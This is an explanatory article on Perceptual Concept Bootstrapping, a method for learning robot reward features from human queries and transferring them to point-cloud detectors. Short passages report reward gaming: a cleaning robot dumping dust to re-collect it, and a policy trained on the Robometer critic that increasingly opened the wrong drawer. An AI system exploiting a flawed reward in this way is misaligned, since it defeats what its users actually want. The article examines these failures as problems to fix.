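# Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping: teaching robots reward features from human queries

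## Why robots need human-taught reward features, and why sensor data makes them costly

Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB) is a method for teaching a robot what a person means by a spatial term such as "near", "upright" or "in front of". The person answers hundreds of questions about simulated scenes, and a small neural network learns the term from those answers. That network then labels 80,000 more scenes, and a second network learns from them to recognize the same property in depth camera data. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues introduced PCB in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) and used the learned concepts to plan movements for a Franka Panda, a seven-joint robot arm.

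The project grew out of an internship in NVIDIA's robotics group, which Bobu's CV dates to summer 2021, during a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The co-authors were Chris Paxton, Wei Yang, Balakumar Sundaralingam and Yu-Wei Chao of NVIDIA, and Maya Cakmak and Dieter Fox, who worked at both NVIDIA and the University of Washington. The team posted a first version in November 2021, and *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted the final one in June 2022. They measured how many answers the method needs by using a simulated human, a program that answers according to a fixed formula for each concept.

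### Reward functions and missing features

A robot that plans its own movements needs some way to compare outcomes. Engineers often supply a reward function, which scores states of the world by how much a person wants them and which the robot tries to maximize. A common form is a weighted sum of reward features, where each feature φ measures one aspect of the state s and each weight w sets how much that aspect counts:

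R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

To score a whole movement, the robot adds up the rewards of the states along the way.

Suppose a person wants a mug to stand upright near a can. The reward function has two features, "near" and "upright", each with a weight of 1, and the robot can produce either of two outcomes.

| Outcome | "near" | "upright" | Score with both features | Score with "near" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
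| Mug tipped over, close to the can | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mug standing, a little further off | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The robot picks the standing mug when it has both features, but without "upright" it picks the tipped one and spills coffee on the table. Adjusting the weight does not help, because any positive weight on "near" keeps the tipped mug ahead, and a negative weight rewards the robot for taking the mug away from the can. More generally, Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, the doctoral thesis that includes PCB as a chapter, notes that a finite list of features limits which reward functions a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them.

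A missing feature also causes a robot to learn the wrong things from people. In one of Bobu's examples, a user pushes a robot arm away because it has come too close. If the robot has no feature for personal space, it can only attribute the push to the features it does have. It may choose the angle of the mug it is holding, and then cause a spill on its next movement. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard case from the AI literature. A cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects can score best by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again, because its reward omits the dust it adds to the floor.

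Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed a model world with limited resources where the reward function covers only some of the state attributes a person values. They derived the exact conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. An arm that plans one placement and stops is a much milder case, with losses closer to those in the table. The paper's remedies still apply to the arm. Outcomes can improve if the reward function refers to the full state or if the person can revise it over time, but revision is practical only when new features are easy to add.

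Designers can write down some features in advance. Almost any engineer will think of efficient movement and the angle of a full cup, but it is much harder to foresee that one user will want the coffee kept away from an expensive laptop, or how far away. Even "near" has no settled definition among roboticists. In one dataset that Paxton helped build, two objects are near when their surfaces are within 5 centimeters of each other. The formula that Bobu, Paxton and colleagues used to test PCB instead gives a score that falls with distance and cuts off at 30 centimeters. Either definition may suit some task but not match what a particular user has in mind, and a user who disagrees can't easily write another. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues describe hand-engineering a concept as hard and slow for an expert and nearly impossible for an untrained person.

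A neural network could also learn the reward directly from demonstrations of the task, without named features. But Bobu argues that a demonstration fits too many explanations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may be protecting the laptop or keeping the cup upright, or may just like curved paths. Ruling out the wrong explanations takes many varied demonstrations, whereas a robot that already has a feature for distance from the laptop could learn the preference from very few. The feature has to be right, because a badly learned one would pass its errors on to everything that uses it.

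### What the simulator knows and what the robot sees

Let s be the complete state of a scene, including the shape, color and pose (position and orientation) of every object. A concept is a function φ(s) that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a property holds in that state. The person has their own version, φ*, and Bobu, Paxton and colleagues assume that the person can answer questions about it reliably enough to teach the robot. The concept the person teaches serves as a reward feature once the robot uses it as a term in an objective. Bobu's thesis calls it a feature throughout.

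A working robot never has access to s. Its depth camera returns a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces. This observation is written o_h = F(s), where F stands for everything that happens between the scene and the sensor reading. F loses information the camera can't see, such as the far side of the mug and whatever stands behind the cereal box. The observation is still high-dimensional, as the subscript h indicates, because a cloud of just 1,000 points contains 3,000 coordinates.

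A simulator, by contrast, stores s directly because it built the scene, so it can supply a second, much shorter observation, o_l = G(s), where "l" stands for "low-dimensional". In PCB, o_l by default contains the objects' poses, their positions relative to each other, and their bounding boxes, which are boxes drawn tightly around each object. This information is privileged, meaning that the simulator supplies it during training but the robot lacks it when it acts. The designer can choose G, unlike F, which the camera fixes. For example, G can leave out object sizes if the person says that size doesn't matter.

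Learning from o_h is much harder than learning from o_l. Given o_l, a network can find the distance between a mug and a can by subtracting their positions. Given o_h, it first has to infer where each object's center lies from the part of its surface that faces the camera, and it has to do so for tall and flat objects, from every viewpoint, with other things in the way. Learning this takes far more examples than the handful that can teach the subtraction, and if a person has to label each example, that means far more work for them.

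### The two older routes

As of 2021, roboticists had two established ways to get a concept from sensor data. The classical way was to estimate the objects' poses and bounding boxes, then compute or learn the concept from those estimates. This keeps human effort low because the learner works with a short, meaningful input, but it makes every concept depend on the quality of the estimates.

*Transferable Task Execution from Pixels through Deep Planning Domain Learning* (Kase, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) shows how much small errors in estimated object poses can reduce a robot's success rate. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to pick up a can of spam or a box of sugar from the counter. With true poses from the simulator, it succeeded in all 20 random environments. With estimates from PoseCNN, a well-established pose estimator, it succeeded 40% of the time with either object. PoseCNN's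 estimates were generally quite accurate, but when one object or the gripper hid much of another, the estimated position could be slightly off, which was enough to make the grasp fail. The paper's own system, which learned statements such as "the gripper is around the sugar box" directly from camera images, succeeded 90% of the time with the spam and 95% with the sugar.

That experiment used two familiar objects and ran entirely in simulation, so it is evidence about occlusion but not about objects the estimator has never seen. In 2021, the concern about unseen objects rested more on argument than on experiments. Yuan, Paxton and colleagues (2021) wrote in *SORNet* that pose estimators are hard to extend to an arbitrary collection of objects. Paxton, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Stable Configurations for Semantic Placement of Novel Objects*, called it unreasonable to assume that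 a robot in a home will have accurate poses for everything around it.

Paxton, Xie and colleagues also ran a test that nearly isolates the effect of imperfect geometry. Their simulator labeled pairs of objects by applying rules to the objects' exact shapes and positions. They compared a network trained on partial point clouds with a baseline that applied nearly the same rules to boxes and centers computed from the point clouds. They scored both by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

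| Relation | Rules on estimated geometry | Network trained on point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| near | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| behind | 0.852 | 0.653 |
| touching | 0.418 | 0.923 |
| centered | 0.035 | 0.659 |

The rules work reasonably well for "near" and beat the network for "behind". They do very poorly on "touching" and "centered", where the definitions depend on differences of about a millimeter and a point cloud that shows only one side of an object puts its center in the wrong place. How well the classical approach works therefore depends a good deal on the concept, and rough geometry can be enough for a loosely defined one.

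The newer approach skipped the estimates and trained a network directly on sensor data, as Paxton, Xie and colleagues did for the right-hand column. It handled partial views and unfamiliar objects better but needed a lot of labeled data. One version of their model, restricted to directional relations such as "left of", used 25,441 simulated scenes with five camera views each and 221,336 relation labels. Yuan and colleagues used ordinary color images instead of point clouds and trained on more than 130,000 simulated sequences of block stacking and more than 24,000 of household objects.

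The simulator labeled all of this data using rules the researchers had written, such as a test of whether one object's center falls inside a wedge-shaped region to the left of another. This makes large datasets easy to produce, but only for concepts someone has already turned into a rule. When the definition exists only in a user's head, the user has to provide the labels. The March 2022 version of the PCB paper says such methods need tens of thousands of labeled examples, and the later version says thousands. If each answer takes five seconds, a person would need almost 14 hours to give 10,000 labels for one concept, and about 42 minutes to give 500.

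Researchers chose these dataset sizes when labels took no human effort, so the sizes don't establish a minimum. A network might learn from less data, but testing that requires training one on the same small number of human answers that PCB receives. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues later made this comparison.

### Using one concept to teach the other

PCB combines the low human effort of the classical route with the direct use of sensor data in the newer one. It rests on the observation that a simulated scene has a single true label, whichever way one describes the scene. If the mug is near the can, that holds for the list of poses and for the point cloud alike. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues write this as an equality for every state s:

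φ*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h), where o_l = G(s) and o_h = F(s)

Here φ_l is the low-dimensional concept, a network that takes privileged information as input, and φ_h is the high-dimensional concept, a network that takes point clouds as input. The equality is an assumption that can fail, for instance when the camera cannot see the part of an object that the concept depends on.

In the first stage, the person labels scenes in the simulator, sometimes after arranging them, and φ_l learns from these labels and the privileged information. In the second stage, the simulator generates many random scenes. φ_l labels each one from its poses and boxes, and φ_h learns to predict those labels from the scene's point cloud. The person answers no questions in this stage, and the robot needs only φ_h and its camera when it acts.

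## Learning the concept from human answers about simulated scenes

The first stage of PCB alternates between asking questions and training. The simulator sets up a scene with a stationary anchor and a moving object, and the concept describes how the moving object relates to the anchor. For "near", the anchor might be a can and the moving object a mug. The robot shows the scene, and the person answers 1 if the concept holds or 0 if it doesn't. The program stores each answer with the scene's complete state, from which it can read off the privileged information o_l. After 100 answers, the program trains the network φ_l on all the data collected so far, then uses the partly trained network to help choose the next 100 scenes.

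*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* takes its objects from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and rescales and rotates them so that their axes match. The poses in o_l are easy to learn from partly because the same orientation then means "standing" for both a mug and a bottle. Without this alignment, φ_l would have to learn separately for each object which way is up.

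φ_l is a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, with 3 layers of 256 units. It trains on a binary cross-entropy loss. For a scene with answer y, the loss is

−[y log φ_l(o_l) + (1 − y) log(1 − φ_l(o_l))]

If the person answers 1, the loss is about 0.1 when the network outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 when it outputs 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the answers.

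People only have to answer yes or no because they may struggle to put a number on how near a mug is. The network still outputs values between 0 and 1, but these don't necessarily measure degrees of nearness. If a person answers yes (1) in 70% of very similar scenes, the loss is lowest when φ_l outputs 0.7. A perfectly consistent person never gives mixed answers like that, so a middling output mostly reflects uncertainty about where the person draws the line. This matters because the robot tries to maximize a reward feature. If the person answers yes for mugs 5 and 15 centimeters away, the robot can't tell from those answers which distance the person prefers.

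### Labels, demonstrations and questions about inputs

PCB's three query types come from *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), which studied robots learning movements such as pouring cereal. In its label queries, the robot performed a movement and asked whether it was correct. A "no" was hard to use, because methods for learning movements usually build on correct examples, and a failed pour doesn't show which part of the movement went wrong. A label query in PCB is about a single still scene, and φ_l is a classifier, so it can learn from a 0 as directly as from a 1.

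In a demonstration query, the robot chooses the objects and the person arranges them. To teach "near", the person might drag the mug next to the can and label the scene 1, then drag it to the far end of the table and label that 0. This requires an interface for moving simulated objects, and the person has to think of useful scenes, but a good teacher can show the robot exactly the cases it needs.

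Feature queries are questions about which parts of the input matter. By default, o_l contains much that is redundant or irrelevant to any one concept, so Bobu, Paxton and colleagues use three questions to reduce the input.

| Question | Answer that removes something | What φ_l no longer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Does the concept concern a single object? | Yes, as for "upright" | The other object's data |
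| Does it depend on absolute or relative poses? | Either one | The other kind of pose |
| Do the objects' sizes matter? | No | The bounding boxes |

If a pose takes seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation, the default input has 24 numbers, not counting the boxes: 14 for the two objects' poses, 7 for their relative pose and 3 for the difference between their positions. For "upright", the three answers reduce the input to the moving object's own pose, which takes seven numbers.

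A wrong answer here can do more damage than a wrong label because it removes information from every scene. Suppose a user judges nearness by the gap between two objects' surfaces but tells the robot that size doesn't matter. φ_l then receives only the objects' positions and orientations. The centers of two large boxes that almost touch can be as far apart as those of two mugs with a wide gap between them, so φ_l can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

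Cakmak and Thomaz found that people value feature queries but sometimes have trouble understanding them. When 12 people learned tasks from an experimenter and could ask any question, 82% of their questions were feature queries. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot, Simon, and 13 of them rated its feature queries the smartest of the three types. But five of the 18 had trouble understanding at least one feature query and needed to hear it again, and one person said that the right answer depended on circumstances. PCB's three questions are simpler than Simon's questions about how to hold and pour from a bottle, but answering them still requires people to reason about a concept in general instead of judging a scene in front of them.

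### Why random scenes teach so little

The easiest way to produce label queries is to place the two objects at random, but for most concepts this rarely produces a positive scene. A mug placed at random, for example, will seldom end up above a cereal box. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues tested nine spatial concepts, and for seven of them the average ratio of positives to negatives in random scenes was 0.08. At that ratio, a person who answers 100 random queries will say "yes" about 7 times, and the network has only those 7 positive examples from which to learn everything the concept covers, across different objects and positions.

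The two exceptions are "near" and "forward". Random placement gives a fairly even mix for "near". The project page for *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* describes "forward" as the whole region ahead of the anchor, which is a large area for a randomly placed object to land in.

With so few positives, a network can match 93% of the answers by always outputting 0. The team therefore evaluated φ_l on held-out scenes that were half positive and half negative, where always outputting 0 is only 50% accurate.

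Their first experiment tested random labels and demonstrations, each with φ_l receiving either the full privileged information or the version cut down by the three feature queries. They trained φ_l on 100 to 1,000 labels or demonstrations for each of the nine concepts. For most concepts, demonstrations gave much better accuracy than the same number of random labels. The exceptions were "near" and "forward", for which random scenes already contain plenty of positives. Feature queries made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts, with both labels and demonstrations. With demonstrations and feature queries combined, accuracy leveled off after about 200 to 300 demonstrations.

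The result for feature queries is the more striking of the two, because answering three questions takes almost no effort compared with providing hundreds of labels. It assumes, though, that the person answers all three correctly.

The team simulated demonstrations by sampling equal numbers of positive and negative scenes instead of having people arrange them, so the comparison with random labels tests how much a balanced dataset helps and shows little about how people teach. Human teachers could do better, for example by placing the mug just inside and just outside the distance that counts as near, or worse, by building the same obvious scene again and again. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz asked people to teach a robot a concept without telling them how, and found that they fell short of the best strategy in several ways. People taught much faster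 when they used that strategy, so a robot that asks for demonstrations might also need to explain what makes a good one.

### Choosing the next hundred scenes

Label queries are quicker to answer than demonstrations, so Bobu, Paxton and colleagues looked for ways to fill each batch with more useful scenes through active learning, in which the learner helps choose its own examples. This is practical at this stage because φ_l trains quickly enough to update between batches. A point-cloud network takes much longer to train, so the person would have to wait between batches.

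The team compared three main rules for choosing a scene:

- **Random** draws the objects and their poses at random, which explores parts of the space that no earlier query has covered.
- **Confusion** picks the scene about which the current network is least certain, argmin |φ_l(s) − 0.5| over possible scenes s.
- **Confrand** chooses at random between the other two for each query.

A fourth rule, augment, can be used with any of these. It takes a scene the person has already labeled positive, or negative if negatives are rarer, and adds noise to it, for instance by shifting the mug a little. When augment is on, the program picks at random between it and the main rule for each query.

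Finding confusing scenes requires a search, because there are too many possible scenes to check them all. The program uses the cross-entropy method, which is separate from the cross-entropy loss. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) describes the method as repeating two steps. The program draws a random sample of candidates, then adjusts the distribution it draws from so that the next sample scores better, usually by fitting the distribution to the best few percent of the candidates.

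One example is a hidden string of ten binary digits. The program can guess a string and find out how many digits are right, but not which ones. It starts with a 50% chance of a 1 in every position and draws 50 guesses. It keeps the best tenth, and if 80% of those have a 1 in the third position, it raises the chance of a 1 there to 80% for the next round. To be in the best tenth, a guess needed 7 correct digits in the first round, 9 in the second and 10 in the third. By then every chance had reached 0 or 100% and matched the hidden string.

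For a confusion query, the candidates are scenes, and the best ones have φ_l closest to 0.5. Suppose a half-trained network for "near" outputs 0.95 when the mug is 5 centimeters from the can, 0.5 at 20 centimeters and 0.02 at 50. In the first sample, the mug's positions are spread across the whole table. The program keeps the scenes where the mug is roughly 20 centimeters away and draws the next sample around those. After a few rounds it has a scene on the network's current boundary, and the person's answer shows which way that boundary should move.

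This is only useful if the boundary is in roughly the right place. A network that has seen seven positives may have found only a small part of the region where the concept holds. Confusion then refines the edge of that part and may never sample the rest, so it helps to mix in random scenes. Augment addresses the shortage of positives more directly. If half the queries in a batch were altered positives, and four in five of those stayed positive, the batch would contain about 44 positives instead of 7. The altered scenes that turned negative would also help, since they show how far the mug can move before the concept stops holding.

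The team tested each main rule with and without augment. Active selection helped most for concepts whose positive examples were hardest to find, while random queries already did well for "near" and "forward". Adding augment generally improved accuracy, especially with few queries. None of the three main rules was best for every concept, but confrand was the most consistent. Accuracy could reach 80% after 500 queries. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues chose confrand with augment and feature queries to train the version of φ_l that labels scenes in the second stage.

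### Labels take less time than demonstrations

Comparing labels and demonstrations by number of queries makes demonstrations look better than they are, because each demonstration takes longer. In the team's timing, an expert answered 100 label queries in 2 minutes (1.2 seconds each) and 100 demonstration queries in 10 minutes (6 seconds each). When Cakmak and Thomaz timed people teaching the robot Simon, a label took 3.3 seconds on average and a demonstration took 24.1.

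| Teaching method | Answers | Time at the expert's pace | Time at the pace of Simon's teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active labels | 500 | 10 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Demonstrations with feature queries | 200 to 300 | 20 to 30 minutes | 80 to 120 minutes |

The right-hand column is at best a rough guide. Simon's teachers moved a physical arm through a whole task, which is slower than dragging a mug across a screen, and they answered only two queries of each type. But they weren't the system's developers, and their label times suggest that 1.2 seconds is fast for someone new to it.

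Because accuracy levels off after so few demonstrations, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues suggest that teaching with demonstrations might take less time overall, even though each one takes longer than a label. But in their own timings, active labels were faster. Part of the gap could come from comparing different levels of accuracy, since the time for labels is how long they took to reach 80%, and the time for demonstrations is how long accuracy took to stop improving. The second stage allows a closer comparison. Point-cloud detectors reached 80% for most concepts with about 500 active labels or about 200 demonstrations, equivalent to 10 and 20 minutes of teaching respectively. Demonstrations would be as fast as active labels only if about 100 were enough.

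The suggestion is more plausible when demonstrations are compared with random labels. In 20 minutes, the expert could give 200 demonstrations or 1,000 random labels. If half the demonstrations are positive, they provide 100 positives, slightly more than the roughly 74 among the random labels, which also include more than 900 negatives. But active selection finds positives without asking the person to build anything.

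These times cover one concept and leave out the pauses while φ_l retrains. At the expert's pace, teaching all nine concepts with 500 labels each would take an hour and a half of nearly continuous yes-or-no answers. Cakmak and Thomaz found in earlier work that people don't enjoy a constant stream of questions from a robot.

### Answers from a formula

The 10-minute figure combines a real expert's speed with the accuracy of the simulated human, which gave all the answers in these experiments. The simulated human computes φ* from the objects' exact positions in the simulator, so its answers are free of the errors a person could make by misjudging distances on a screen, getting tired, or changing standards over 500 questions.

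To test how much labeling mistakes matter, the team randomly flipped 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the labels and retrained φ_l each time. Flipping 50% is the same as answering by coin toss. Accuracy fell as more labels were flipped, but it held up reasonably well for most concepts between 1% and 10% before dropping severely at 25% and above.

Randomly flipped answers do fairly little harm because they are spread across all scenes. Each wrong answer is usually outweighed in training by many correct answers to similar scenes. People, however, are more likely to make mistakes on particular kinds of scenes. Someone looking at a scene from a low angle may consistently judge objects to be closer together than they are. These wrong answers all push the learned boundary in the same direction, so asking more questions only reinforces the wrong boundary.

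Active selection could make this worse. Confusion-based selection picks scenes on the network's boundary, which moves toward the person's own boundary as training goes on, where scenes are hardest for that person to judge. Someone who makes mistakes in 3% of random scenes might make them in a much larger share of the selected scenes, so the 10% tolerance isn't a direct measure of how careful a real teacher has to be.

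Some answers will be wrong because neither option fits. One of Simon's teachers approved a way of pouring cereal and later explained that it would only work with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz recommended that robots learn to accept answers such as "sometimes". PCB has no such option, although its loss function could take a label of 0.5 without change.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that random flips may be a poor model of human error and that concepts taught by real people still need testing. Bobu made the same two points in 2023.

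## Training the point-cloud detector and using it on a robot

For the second stage of PCB, a program generates 80,000 random scenes in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator from NVIDIA, and φ_l labels them. Each scene contains two ShapeNet objects in random poses, and the camera's position changes from scene to scene, so one object sometimes hides part of the other.

At the expert's pace of 1.2 seconds per label, a person would need almost 27 hours to label 80,000 scenes. The program can also label so many scenes that it doesn't have to choose them carefully. Even when only about 7% of random scenes are positive, 80,000 scenes contain almost 6,000 positives, compared with about 37 among 500.

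φ_h trains on these labels with the same kind of loss as φ_l. It is a PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds. The points in a cloud have no natural order, so a PointNet applies the same small network to every point and combines the results in a way that ignores order, for instance by keeping the largest value of each output. The input already separates the moving object's points from the anchor's.

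### The nine concepts

For each concept, the team wrote a formula that served as φ* for the simulated human's answers and for the final tests. The formulas rely on axes built into the object models. Each object's z-axis points up when it is standing normally, and its x-axis points toward its front.

| Concept | What the formula measures | Cut-off | Objects used |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | Angle between the vertical and the line from the anchor to the moving object | 45° | All |
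| above (boxes) | Overlap of the two bounding boxes, seen from overhead | None | All |
| near | Inverse of the distance between the objects | 0.3 m | All |
| upright | Angle between the moving object's z-axis and the vertical | 45° | Mugs, bottles, pans and others with a clear upright position |
| aligned horizontally | Angle between the objects' x-axes | 45° | Cutlery, hammers, scissors and similar |
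| aligned vertically | Angle between the objects' z-axes | 45° | Bottles, boxes, cans and similar |
| forward | Angle between the anchor's x-axis and the line to the moving object | None | Hammers, pans, teapots |
| front | Same as "forward" | 45° | Hammers, pans, teapots |
| top | Angle between the anchor's z-axis and the line to the moving object | 45° | Same as "upright" |

With a 45° cut-off, a mug whose center is 20 centimeters higher than the can's counts as "above" the can only if the mug is less than 20 centimeters off to the side. "Top" differs from "above" when the anchor has tipped over, because the region that counts as "top" tips with the anchor. "Forward" and "front" have the same description, but only "front" has the cut-off, so it covers a cone ahead of the anchor, while "forward" covers everything on that side.

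The first three concepts depend mainly on where the objects are. The other six also depend on which way an object faces, which a network given only a point cloud has to infer from the object's shape. For example, a bowl is upright when its opening faces up, which can't be determined from the position of its center.

### Recognizing a concept in new scenes

*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* reports two tests of φ_h. The classification test uses 20,000 held-out scenes, half of them positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The optimization test starts from 1,000 scenes where the concept is absent. The cross-entropy method finds the pose of the moving object that φ_h scores highest, and the measure is how many of the resulting scenes satisfy φ*. Both tests compare PCB with direct training, in which the same PointNet learns from the simulated human's answers without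 φ_l.

| Answers | Test | PCB | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Classification | At least 80% for most concepts after 500 labels | About 70% for the three position concepts, near 50% for the other six |
| Labels | Optimization | Over 50% for most concepts | Barely above 10% for several |
| Demonstrations | Classification | At least 80% for most concepts after 200 demonstrations | About 80% for the three position concepts, barely above 50% for the other six |
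| Demonstrations | Optimization | Over 50% for most concepts | Barely above 25% for several |

PCB's labels came from actively selected scenes, while the direct network was first trained on random ones, so some of PCB's lead could have come from how its scenes were selected. The team therefore trained the direct network on the scenes and answers PCB had collected. Its classification accuracy moved closer to PCB's on the three position concepts but stayed near chance on the other six. PCB's advantage on those six must come mostly from φ_l. The comparison still favors PCB slightly, because the program chose the scenes to reduce uncertainty in φ_l and because the direct network can't use the answers to feature queries. But the same pattern appeared with demonstrations, which the program didn't select for either network.

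The results for "forward" help explain why direct training fails. Direct training learned "near" fairly well but "forward" hardly at all. The likely reason is that even 1,000 partial point clouds are too few to learn which way hammers, pans and teapots face. A shortage of positive examples can't explain the difference, because random scenes contain plenty for both concepts.

All these figures come from a single random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights. A gap between 80% and 50% that recurs across six concepts is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences, such as those on the three position concepts, could change with another seed.

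### Why good classification can mislead an optimizer

PCB's two accuracy figures have different baselines. In the optimization test, placing the object at random satisfies most of the concepts only about 7% of the time, so 50% is a large improvement, while the 10% from some directly trained networks is barely better than chance. But a robot that puts the mug in the wrong place up to half the time is much less useful than you might expect from a detector that is 80% accurate.

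Suppose a detector for "upright" is perfect except that it gives the same score to a mug standing on its base and one standing on its rim. About 15% of random orientations are within 45° of upright, and another 15% are within 45° of upside down. The upside-down mugs make up about 17% of the negatives, so the detector gets all the positives and 83% of the negatives right, for a classification accuracy of 91%. But an optimizer that maximizes the detector's score will leave about half its mugs upside down, because both orientations score equally well.

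Robometer, a much larger model that Bobu and Fox helped develop, has a similar weakness. It scores camera images of a robot at work against a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, that fell to 54%, close to chance.

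The team then trained the robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, to maximize Robometer's score. In simulation, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by 10.9. On a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each policy setup, successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open had only 10% wrong-drawer failures on the arm.

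Luo and colleagues explain this with average scores. Before training, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as successes at 0.64 and far above the average of 0.32 for all attempts. Training shifts a policy toward behavior that scores higher than the alternatives, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common. PCB searches for a single pose instead of training a policy, but it also chooses by score, so optimization accuracy is the better guide to how φ_h will perform on a robot.

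One remedy is to train a detector on near misses. *PAKT* (2026) describes a classifier for whether a robot has completed a task such as inserting a memory module into a computer. Its training data contain roughly 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives, and the negatives deliberately include incomplete insertions and contact at the wrong slot. PCB could collect near misses without extra human answers by searching for the poses that φ_h scores highest, labeling them with φ_l and adding them to the training data. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues did not try this, and it would correct φ_h only where φ_l is right.

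### On the Franka Panda

To test φ_h on the real arm, a user picks a concept, an anchor and an object to move. A segmentation network separates the objects in the depth camera's view, including objects that weren't in its training data. The cross-entropy method then searches for a new pose for the moving object. For each candidate pose, the program moves the object's points rigidly and computes φ_h on the resulting cloud. After the search, the network 6-DOF GraspNet generates possible grasps, and the standard algorithm RRT-Connect plans the arm's path.

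The search also includes a small penalty for turning the object:

d(q₁, q₂) = λ(1 − ⟨q₁, q₂⟩), with λ = 0.001

Here q₁ is the candidate rotation and q₂ is no rotation, each written as four numbers (a quaternion). ⟨q₁, q₂⟩ is 1 when the object doesn't turn and 0 when it turns by 180°, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.001 at a half turn. φ_h runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty matters only when candidates have almost identical scores. For example, "near" doesn't depend on orientation, so the penalty slightly favors keeping a standing mug upright.

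Moving the points rigidly creates a problem because the camera has seen only one side of the mug. If the program turns the mug halfway around, the cloud contains the side that would now face away from the camera and lacks the side the camera would see. The training scenes contain no such clouds, so φ_h may be less reliable on large rotations.

The project page for *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* shows five tasks: placing a mug above a cookie box, moving one box near another, standing a cup upright, putting a mug in front of a hammer and putting a mug on top of a bowl. Bobu reports that the search found good poses even for real objects new to the system. But the team gives no success rate or number of trials, so the robot tests show that φ_h can work on real camera data, but not how often it does.

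Bobu describes two kinds of failure. Segmentation can fail when large parts of an object are hidden, which spoils the input to φ_h. The moved object sometimes collides with the anchor because the search maximizes the concept without checking for collisions.

The team suggests addressing the collisions by using φ_h inside the planner that Paxton and colleagues built for placing unfamiliar objects. That planner has a second network that predicts whether a placement is physically realistic. In 100 simulated kitchen scenes, the planner without this network found a pose that satisfied the requested relation every time, but only 3 of the poses were realistic. With the network, it satisfied the relation in 93 scenes and found a realistic pose in 87. The share of objects that stayed within 5 centimeters of where the planner put them rose from 25% to 71%.

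Paxton and colleagues also counted successful placements on a Franka Panda, with three attempts for each of eight objects. The robot succeeded in 15 of 24 attempts on a clear table and 5 of 24 with a large box on it. Failed grasps were the most common cause of failure. PCB's robot tests depend on the same sequence of segmentation, grasping and motion planning, so even a perfect φ_h would not guarantee a successful placement.

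### Errors that more simulated scenes can't fix

If φ_l labels 85% of the 80,000 scenes correctly, 12,000 labels are wrong. These errors do more harm than randomly flipped labels would, because φ_l is a fixed function and makes the same mistake on the same kind of scene. For example, if φ_l has learned that "near" extends to 40 centimeters when the person's limit is 30, it labels every scene with the mug 35 centimeters from the can as a 1, and φ_h learns the 40-centimeter limit. Training on 800,000 scenes would only make φ_h match that wrong limit more precisely.

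In *Pseudo2Real* (2025), for example, one speech recognition model transcribed recordings to train another. The first model transcribed "said" as "side" because of a speaker's accent, and the second then made the same mistake on new speech. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models and found that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit wrong approvals that follow a pattern.

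With 500 active labels, φ_l and φ_h both reach roughly 80% accuracy, so the second stage seems to lose little accuracy. Most of φ_h's remaining errors probably come from φ_l, and reducing them takes more or better answers from the person. One can easily check whether this holds for a particular concept by setting aside some of the person's answers and testing both networks on them.

Other errors arise when the equality φ*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h) fails. Suppose a user considers a mug to be near a laptop only if nothing is between them. Because o_l describes only those two objects, the user can give different answers for scenes with the same o_l, and φ_l can only learn an average. The designer could add the other objects to o_l, but Bobu cautions that more privileged information may require more human answers.

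The camera can cause the same problem for φ_h. If a box hides a teapot's spout and handle, the visible points may fit a teapot facing either way. φ_l receives the true pose and labels some of these scenes 1 and others 0, so φ_h learns a score in between. This score is a sensible estimate, but the robot can't use it to determine where the front of the teapot is.

### Human work in the object models

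PCB's short teaching times also depend on the shared axes of the object models. People helped create those axes, as Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues (2015) explain in *ShapeNet*. Software computed the main axes of a model, and a person chose which of six directions was up. An algorithm then aligned the models within each category, and experts corrected its mistakes. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues credit Weiyu Liu for the aligned version they used.

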